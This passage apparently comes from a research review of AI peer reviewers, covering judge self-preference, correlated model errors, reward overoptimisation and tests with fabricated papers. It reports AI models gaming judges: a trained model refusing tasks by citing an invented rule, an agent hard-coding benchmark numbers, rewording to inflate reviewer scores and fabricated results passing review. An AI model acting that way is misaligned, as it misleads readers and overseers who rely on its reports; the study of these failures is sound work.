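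Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a simpler explanation for this pattern. A judge that cannot solve a question may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. The researchers took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and repeated the measurement. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

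Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. The table shows some of the results. Its middle column is the first column minus the last.

| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Chance of choosing another model's worse answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28% | 30% | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 |
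| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62% | 43% | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 |

The last row is a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment on one of their collections, and the effect reverses. GPT-5 decided which summaries were better in the rerun, so that result depends on another model's judgment. The mathematics and general knowledge rows have answer keys, but some of these rows cover few questions (only 20 for Qwen2.5 on mathematics). All the judges are older models, and within several model families the larger ones kept more of the bias, so the small average offers little reassurance about current models.

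The middle column is as worrying for peer review as the last. Qwen2.5 72B chose another model's wrong answer over a right one 43% of the time on the general knowledge questions it had answered incorrectly. Assigning papers to a reviewer from a different company would remove the 19 points of self-preference but would not change the 43%.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict may not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and the Qwen models' self-preference tended to rise.

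Hiding the author's name looks more useful. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list and then score one another's choices. The choices contain no prose, so a judge cannot respond to writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had made a choice. They scored a choice higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. An AI reviewer should therefore not be told which model wrote a paper, although it could still respond to the paper's writing style.

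### Preference for machine-written text

A reviewer might also favour machine prose in general. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products and new abstracts for 100 scientific papers. They showed judge models the human and machine versions together and asked which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review. Both versions described the same item, so a consistent preference must come from the presentation.

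GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description 88% of the time, while human research assistants, who did not know which description GPT-4 had written, chose it 28% of the time. For paper abstracts, the figures were 77% and 60%. The human figures include people who had no preference. Without them, the human figure for abstracts rises to 65%, which reduces the gap between GPT-4 and people to about 12 points.

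Laurito and colleagues see a clear bias in the product experiment but call the experiment on papers inconclusive, because GPT-4 may simply write better abstracts. The human sample was small and the models are old. Still, even if people share the models' preference, it would reward polished writing rather than better research.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two models have correlated errors if they get the same items wrong more often than they would by chance. The simplest test is to take multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong option.

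Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using two public sets of results. In one, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. In the other, from the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time, against about 13% at random.

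The random baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. But that doesn't explain why accurate models agreed with each other more. On HELM, being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. Choosing author and reviewer models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in their errors.

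Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a more refined measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 9%, and they would choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or 3% of all questions. They would therefore agree on 52% by chance. If they actually give the same answer 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always give the same answer. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two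 models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models as right or wrong. The judges had no answer key, and the questions were hard ones from the MMLU-Pro benchmark with the multiple-choice options removed. Models more similar to a judge tended to receive higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to be more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

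In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. When the same questions were multiple-choice, Qwen2.5 7B got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. If neither model did better without the options, the judge must have accepted at least roughly half of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers and a third of the Llama model's. The false acceptance rate is high even for the Llama model, which is from a different family than the judge.

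Kim, Garg and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge credits wrong answers that match its own and penalises correct answers that differ, so it overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. An AI reviewer that compared a paper's conclusion with its own prior belief would likewise favour papers that share its mistakes over papers that correct them. However, using the judge's answers as the key makes this result almost inevitable, whereas a reviewer that follows a paper's argument could revise its initial judgement.

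Both groups found that stronger models are more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Their analysis of the cause is preliminary.

### Results with current models

The trend continues in the newest models. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Among the five open-weight models, it was 0.20 and 0.29. By the panel formula in the previous section, the three strong judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

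A high correlation does not by itself mean that more errors get through, because strong judges make fewer errors to begin with. If two judges are each wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

The last two columns of this table apply the formula to the average judge in each group.

| Judges and dataset | One judge wrong | Error correlation | Both wrong | Second wrong when the first is |
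|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, RewardBench | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 47% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, RewardBench | 8% | 0.56 | 5% | 60% |
| Open-weight, PKU-SafeRLHF | 35% | 0.29 | 19% | 54% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, PKU-SafeRLHF | 29% | 0.60 | 21% | 72% |

On RewardBench, two strong judges are both wrong less than a third as often as two weak ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, two strong judges are both wrong slightly more often than two weak ones, although each strong judge is more accurate alone. Stronger reviewers help a great deal on tasks where greater capability makes them more accurate. On other tasks, adding a second strong reviewer helps little.

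Faulty labels could account for much of the correlation. When a label marks the wrong answer as better, every good judge disagrees with it, and the experiment counts them all as wrong. Suppose 5% of the RewardBench labels are wrong, and the three judges are right 97% of the time and make mistakes independently. They would then appear to be about 92% accurate with an error correlation of about 0.59, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same explanation would require about 24% of the labels to be wrong, which is less plausible unless many of those labels record preferences that the models do not share.

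Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random for a panel of open-weight judges, and the correlation only moved from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly affect their correlation, whereas the strong judges' correlation is much more sensitive to wrong labels.

Adding weaker judges to a panel of strong ones gives more independent opinions and can make the majority vote more accurate, but a smaller panel of strong judges can do better still. On RewardBench, the errors of the strong judges and the weaker, open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five open-weight judges to six strong ones, three of them Gemini models, raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3% on RewardBench.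 *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in classifying political texts, where generative models shared more mistakes with each other than with RoBERTa, an older type of language model.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how many errors a whole group misses. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) that every model got wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

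The format of the questions also mattered. When Chen removed the answer options from graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. Multiple-choice tests can hide a shared blind spot like this because, with only four options and dozens of models, at least one model usually picks the right answer by luck. However, a panel of five models graded the free answers, and it might have had blind spots of its own.

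A majority vote may be wrong even when some of the models are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A conference that settled disagreements between AI reviewers by vote would sometimes overrule the reviewer that had found the flaw.

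*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. That comparison needs care because correlated errors don't always come from bad reasoning. An unlikely event makes all forecasters miss together, even if their reasoning was perfect.

### From short answers to whole papers

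Models that grade answers tend to follow the answer they are shown, and they probably do the same when reviewing papers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, each twice with the order of the answers swapped, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. Some of the questions were elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked separately. When it was told to solve the problem first, the failures fell to 6, but in many cases it still copied the mistake from the answer it was shown. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

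GPT-4 is an old model and 20 gradings are few, but the remedy shows how papers differ. A reviewer can derive a theorem or choose a suitable statistical test before it reads the author's version, but it cannot work out what an experiment measured. Those claims can only be checked against the author's data, which the reviewer often does not have.

Shared misconceptions should carry over too, when a flaw results from faulty knowledge. If most models wrongly treat a certain test as suitable for a certain kind of data, an AI author may misuse it and an AI reviewer may approve. But fabrication need not involve a misconception. Kimi Code wrote its benchmark results into the program as fixed numbers, and this did not stem from a false belief about vision models. A reviewer with quite different training would have missed the fabrication just as easily if it saw only the manuscript. Measured correlations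 between models' answers are therefore weak evidence of how often fabrication gets through review.

Even for honest mistakes, the experiments measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, which is slightly different from how often a reviewer would miss an author's error. The multiple-choice results are too optimistic about review in one respect, because a reviewer can overlook a mistake without sharing the author's mistaken view. They are also too pessimistic, because checking an argument can be easier than producing one, so a reviewer may catch an error that it would have made as an author. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

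Accuracy on short answers is also weak evidence of accuracy on papers. In a pairwise test, one of the two answers is always better, while a reviewer usually sees one paper and has to decide whether it is good enough. A paper also contains many claims. If a reviewer checks 20 claims in a sound paper and judges each correctly 92% of the time, independently, it will wrongly object to at least one claim in 81% of sound papers. A reviewer that rejected every paper with an objection would accept very few, so the verdict depends on how it weighs objections against each other. Tests with short answers do not measure this.

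In the experiment closest to paper review, Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Shared mistakes are hard to measure without an answer key, so the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and counted any difference from their ratings as a model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

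Some of that correlation comes from the human ratings. If a human rater is unusually harsh on one résumé, every model appears too generous on it. The same would happen with papers, since human scores contain so much personal opinion. If two AI reviewers had as much noise in their scores as a human reviewer and no mistakes in common, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.5 when measured against a single human score, and 0.25 against the average of three. A correlation between AI reviewers' errors is therefore evidence of shared blind spots only to the extent that it exceeds these figures, unless the faults in the papers are known in advance.

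## Experiments in which authors or models learn from the AI reviewer's score

In the experiments so far, nobody wrote the answers to get a higher score from the judge. But an author may revise a paper until an AI reviewer scores it highly, and a developer may train a model on the reviewer's scores. Either the author or the model may end up exploiting whatever the reviewer overrates. The score then keeps rising but no longer tracks the quality it should measure, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

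### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this effect grows. They needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" model and treated its judgements as the truth. This model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), marked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. Smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate those labels. The researchers then optimised another model's answers to score higher on a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

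They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The amount of optimisation, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

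KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation later reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

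The table works through best-of-n with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at about 147 answers. At 60,000 answers it is a third smaller, although the proxy's score keeps rising. With 24 million, the answer the proxy scores highest would be no better than one picked at random. But ten answers are enough to get most of the gain, so moderate selection is worthwhile in this example.

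Gao and colleagues show that independent noise cannot explain the decline in the gold score, because such noise only makes the gain smaller, as in the earlier algebra for choosing among drafts. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Similarly, if clean results usually came from careful experiments in the papers used to train an AI reviewer, the reviewer could keep rewarding clean results even when the experiments were not careful.

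Larger proxies and more training data both made overoptimisation less severe. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger answering model did not make the problem worse, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that an optimiser should stop at a KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or reinforcement learning.

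Fresh labels also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates training in which the proxy learns from new gold labels every round. Overoptimisation shrinks with each round but doesn't disappear, and the improvement begins to level off after three rounds.

A more recent experiment shows that even the gold score can mislead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, some of which reasoned before scoring. Models trained against the judges that did not reason eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them while the gold score fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

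Models trained against reasoning judges also kept improving on the gold judge's scores. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the task, cite an invented rule against it and declare the refusal correct. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, and so did GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

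Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a non-reasoning judge given a rubric written by the gold judge scored 89.7, and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet the gold score collapsed only for models trained against the non-reasoning judge. An AI reviewer that agrees well with human scores on old papers could likewise fail once authors start writing for it.

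### Essays revised to please a judge

Overoptimisation can also happen without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had models revise 23 college application essays. One copy of a model judged the essay, giving feedback and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it in response. After five rounds, three human readers with a background in the humanities graded each draft on the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

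When GPT-3.5 both revised and scored the essays, its scores rose well above the human scores, which dropped in the last round. The human raters agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but in their view the essays' depth, detail and style leveled off after one round or got worse. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores for its later drafts were rising.

Much of the gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores seems to have come from the history of earlier drafts and feedback that the judge shared with the author. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was wider when the judge and the author both saw the same three earlier rounds than when both saw only one, and it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds.

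Pan and colleagues suspect that using one model for both roles worsens the problem, because author and judge then favor the same shortcuts. They didn't test this with two different models. The fresh copy was the same model and still scored much as people did, which is some evidence against their explanation. At least for GPT-3.5, hiding the earlier drafts from the reviewer may matter more than switching to another company's model.

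### Training on a model's judgments

Separating author and reviewer by company can also fail if the author model was trained on the reviewer model's output. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judge models favour students trained on the judges' own output, and calls the bias hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on some types of question. Many of a reviewer's judgments, such as whether a contribution is significant, are subjective. A conference that compared only the names of the author and reviewer models would not see that one had been trained on the other's output.

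In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, scores them, learns to prefer the ones it scored highest, and repeats the process. One version asks the model to award each answer up to five points. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a prompt for this, in which the first three points are for relevance, coverage and usefulness. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses another version, which uses no scoring prompt and rewards each answer according to the probability the model assigns to it.

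The probability version shows why such training can help at first and then stall. Suppose that on 70% of questions a model's most probable answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30%, its most probable answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy starts at 48%. If training continues until the model always gives its most probable answer, accuracy rises to 70%. More rounds of self-reward can't raise it further, because the model gets the remaining 30% of questions wrong every time.

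Training also stalls when a judge gives nearly every answer the top score. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen2.5 7B judge without special training gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. Many training methods score several answers to the same question and update the model using only the differences between those scores. If each answer independently had the same chance of a top score as those samples, all the answers in a group of eight would get it 69% of the time, leaving no differences to train on. *GRRM* (2026) describes the same saturation in machine translation. An AI reviewer with severe rating compression is therefore poorly suited to training models as well as to filtering papers.

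A stronger outside judge does not necessarily help much. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with checkable answers. The model solved 18.75% of the test problems on the first attempt when it scored its own work, and 19.69% when a larger model, Qwen3-30B, did the scoring. Ranking answers by how certain the model was when it wrote them worked better than either judge, with 29.25% solved in the best case.

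AI reviewers are also learning from judge models. In its second training phase, *ProReviewer* (2026) gives a judge model's rating of its reviews a weight of 2, compared with 1 for matching human scores. The loop is only partly closed, because the human scores still pull the reviewer back if the judge's ratings drift, although they count for less.

### A paper-writing model and its reviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the scores of an AI reviewer, CycleReviewer, to train a model to write machine learning papers. CycleReviewer had been trained on the ICLR 2024 reviews of 4,189 papers. On other papers from that conference, it predicted human scores better than another human reviewer did. Its scores differed from the human reviewers' average by 0.92 points, while a single human reviewer's differed from the others' by 1.16.

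The writing model produced three papers for each set of references. It was then trained to write more like the paper CycleReviewer scored highest and less like the one CycleReviewer scored lowest. To save time, the researchers had the model invent its experimental results, so CycleReviewer could reward results only for looking convincing.

This training raised the average AI score from 5.12 to 5.36. Selection raised it much more, to 7.02, when the researchers generated 100 papers and kept the best. Three experts then read papers selected this way, without knowing who or what had written them.

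| Papers | Average AI score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Preprints (AI score) or ICLR 2024 submissions (human score) | 5.24 | 5.5 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

The AI reviewer scored the selected papers higher than published work, but the experts scored them lower than the average submission. The comparison is rough because the human scores for the conference papers came from ICLR's own reviewers, and the two columns do not cover the same sets of papers. But AI and human readers both rated CycleResearcher's papers higher than The AI Scientist's.

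The experts never rated unselected CycleResearcher papers, so choosing the best of 100 may have improved quality a little, left it unchanged or made it worse. Weng and colleagues describe the increase from 5.36 to 7.02 as evidence of higher-quality papers. The human scores cannot confirm that, and they show that 7.02 greatly overstates the selected papers' quality.

### Revisions that human readers preferred

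In other experiments, people did see an improvement. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first searched for a reviewing rubric that would predict how many influential citations a paper receives in its first year. A model then rewrote papers to score higher on that rubric, with instructions to change the presentation but not the experimental results. Human experts preferred the rewritten paper to the original 79% of the time.

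That is good evidence that the AI feedback made the papers better to read, which is one purpose of review. It does not show whether the papers became more accurate, because the system did not change the results.

In *ARISE* (2025), four experts scored five AI-written survey papers, which summarise the research on a topic, before and after an AI system revised them against a rubric. The average score rose from 70.2 to 83.7 out of 100, and every survey gained at least 10 points. The experts scored with the same rubric, so their scores show that people could see the improvements the system was aiming for, but the experts and the system could both have missed faults the rubric didn't cover.

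AI reviews also seem to respond to real progress on a draft. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found that, across 20 computer architecture submissions, AI reviewers raised fewer major objections and identified more of the human reviewers' concerns as drafts matured. The change was clearest for papers with weak first drafts. The AI panel also scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones on average, but it could not reliably predict which papers would be accepted.

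### When the score and the quality part

Much depends on whether the author can fix the problem or only describe the work differently. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers, along with their code. Over five rounds, the system could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript, as long as it kept the paper's central idea. The reviewer saw only the current version. By the researchers' count, the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself.

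*HLER* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an AI system that wrote economics papers and revised them after AI review. Over 12 runs, the average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3. Clarity gained 2.1 points and the credibility of the method for identifying cause and effect gained 1.4, but novelty gained only 0.3. This is mildly reassuring, because a reviewer that rewarded any confident revision would probably have raised the novelty scores too. But the same AI reviewer requested the changes and graded them, so some of the increase may merely reflect compliance with its requests.

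Vats and colleagues addressed that problem by also scoring the revised papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had not guided the revisions. It too gave later versions higher scores, but this is weaker support than human readers would provide. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. The trick that worked on GPT-4.1 also shows that a judge not used in the training can share the weakness that the training exploited. The new experiments are better evidence that AppliedScientist improved the papers, since someone could rerun them.

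Scores can rise without any new research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* gave a model a paper's source text and AI review, and had it make cosmetic changes to raise the score. The study calls this "paper laundering" and found it easy to do. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) measured the effect of changes in wording alone. Rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.29 points on average, or 0.46 when the reviewers were told to be strict. Rewrites by GPT-5.5 gained less than 0.05 in both cases, so the gain depends heavily on which model rewrites the paper.

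The papers the AI reviewer had scored lowest gained the most from this rewording. Papers that started at 1 to 3 rose by 1.42 points on average, while those that started at 8 or above fell by 0.88. The change in score depended much less on how humans had rated the papers' quality. Part of this pattern is probably chance, since a paper with an unusually low score tends to score higher the next time even if nobody has changed it. An author who rewords and resubmits a rejected paper benefits from chance as well as from the rewording.

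Scores alone therefore can't show whether a revision improved the research. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated a conference in which authors used AI reviews to revise rejected papers, then resubmitted them. Average scores rose by 0.30 for AI-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones, about as much as Opus 4.8 gained from wording changes alone, although the two experiments used different reviewers and papers. The AI reviewers had accepted all the AI-written papers by the third round, while 5% of the human-written papers had still not been accepted after six. This could indicate a bias towards AI-written work, but the evidence is mixed, since AI-written papers received lower AI scores than human-written ones on *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform with AI reviewers.

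The gains from rewording came mostly in the first two rounds of revision. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, human readers saw little improvement after the first round except in grammar and punctuation. One or two rounds of AI feedback may therefore provide most of the benefit with less risk of overoptimisation. Some systems already use the reviewer selectively. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), for example, turns its AI reviewer off while exploring a dataset and on to test specific hypotheses.

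But limiting the number of revisions would not have helped with CycleResearcher. It was trained using scores for thousands of earlier papers, so even its first draft of a new paper reflected the reviewer's preferences.

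## Tests on papers with known fabrications and errors

The tests that come closest to measuring how many bad papers an AI reviewer would accept use papers with faults that the researchers planted or the authors later admitted.

### Papers about experiments that never took place

Jiang and colleagues built BadScientist, a system in which GPT-5 wrote machine learning papers about experiments that never took place. GPT-5 proposed the topics, made up the results and produced complete papers with figures, tables and citations. Each of five sets of papers used a different strategy to look convincing, and a sixth set combined all five. Unlike CycleResearcher, the system could not tailor papers to reviewers' preferences, because it had no information about the reviewers and no access to their reviews.

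Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers from the text alone, and the researchers averaged the models' overall scores. To set acceptance thresholds, the researchers first ran the same panel on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They chose a threshold of 7 because it brought the panel's acceptance rate closest to ICLR's 31.7%. They also used a looser threshold of 6.67, and estimated that ICLR had accepted at least half of the real papers that scored that high.

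| What made the fabricated papers look convincing | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Selective comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

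At the threshold of 7, the panel accepted fabricated papers from every set at least as often as real submissions, and those from the most successful set about twice as often. Leniency cannot explain this, because the researchers had already adjusted the threshold for it.

The exact percentages are less certain. One more point from one reviewer raises an average of three whole-number scores from 6.67 to 7, and that difference decided the outcome for 15% to 18% of the papers in each set. The percentages are also consistent with sets of about 100 papers, so chance could shift each one by about 10 percentage points.

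### Concerns that did not change the verdict

GPT-5 checked the reviewers' comments for concerns about the integrity of the work. By its count, o3 raised such concerns about 26% to 51% of the papers, depending on the set, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each raised them about no more than 9% in any set.

Even when o3 raised a concern, it gave the paper an accepting score 26% to 52% of the time. This was most common for the papers with elaborate statistics. The share for o4-mini was 50% to 100%, but it raised so few concerns that these percentages are based on a handful of papers.

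Jiang and colleagues call this "concern-acceptance conflict". It can happen because the panel decides only on the overall score, and the procedure doesn't require a model to lower that score when it raises a suspicion. A model can list implausible results as one weakness among several and give more weight to the paper's apparent strengths, much as novelty can offset poor rigour in Georgantas's formula.

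They recommend that a conference should not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This rule would have stopped only some of the fabricated papers. In the set with very large improvements, the panel accepted 67%, and at least one reviewer raised a concern about 39.5%. Even if all the flagged papers were among the accepted ones, at least 27% of the set would have been accepted under the rule.

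The researchers also told the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%. Oddly, acceptance at the threshold of 7 also rose, from 28% to 44%.

The acceptance figures combine real and fabricated papers, so they don't show whether the instruction made the panel easier to fool. All 16 extra acceptances could have been real papers, in which case the panel would have improved. The original panel also accepted only 28 of the 100 papers, whereas the rates in the main experiment imply about 40 if the fabricated papers came evenly from the six sets. The safest reading is that the instruction produced many more concerns without making the panel stricter overall.

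### How often a flag is right

Each model also had to label the same 100 papers as supported or as a fabrication risk, in one version while reviewing them and in the other as its only task. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, and guessing would give 50%.

The best result came from o3 when it also wrote a review. It flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers and 44.9% of the real ones. Without the review, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. GPT-4.1 flagged no papers when it also wrote a review.

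A half-fabricated test set makes a detector look more useful than it would be at a conference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are fabricated. At its best rates, o3 would flag about 82 of them, along with about 404 of the 900 real papers. Only 82 of 486 flags, or 17%, would be right. In general,

share of flags that are right = (s × p) / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of papers that are fabricated, s is the share of fabricated papers that the detector flags, and f is the share of real papers that it flags.

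| Share of submissions fabricated | Flags per 1,000 papers | Flags that are right | Unflagged papers that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 633 | 65% | 25% |
| 10% | 486 | 17% | 3.6% |
| 3.3% | 461 | 6% | 1.1% |

*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a conference where 3.3% of papers are fabricated, in line with survey estimates from 2009. The share could be much higher among AI-written papers, and a larger share of flagged papers would then be fabricated.

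If one paper in ten were fabricated, then for half its flags to be right, a detector that still caught 81.6% of fabricated papers could flag no more than 9% of real ones. A flag from o3 is therefore a poor reason to reject a paper. Flags could still help to decide which papers need an outside check, since only 3.6% of unflagged papers would be fabricated, compared with 10% of all submissions. But checking every flagged paper would mean checking nearly half of all submissions.

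Specialised detectors may do better. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) looks for mismatches between the text and the numbers in a paper's tables, and reports a high detection rate with few false alarms. It does less well on papers from models not used in its development. Its tests suggest that heavily trained chat models can be worse at this task than older, less refined ones, because they smooth over inconsistencies.

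### How far the BadScientist result extends

The three reviewers in BadScientist are now old models, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the experiment with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on papers by three coding agents. It accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 5% of Kimi Code's, compared with 52% of the human-written papers that ICLR had rejected. So AI reviewers do not accept machine-written papers indiscriminately. But these agents were not trying to produce convincing fabrications, and a reviewer can reject a paper with invented results merely for its other weaknesses.

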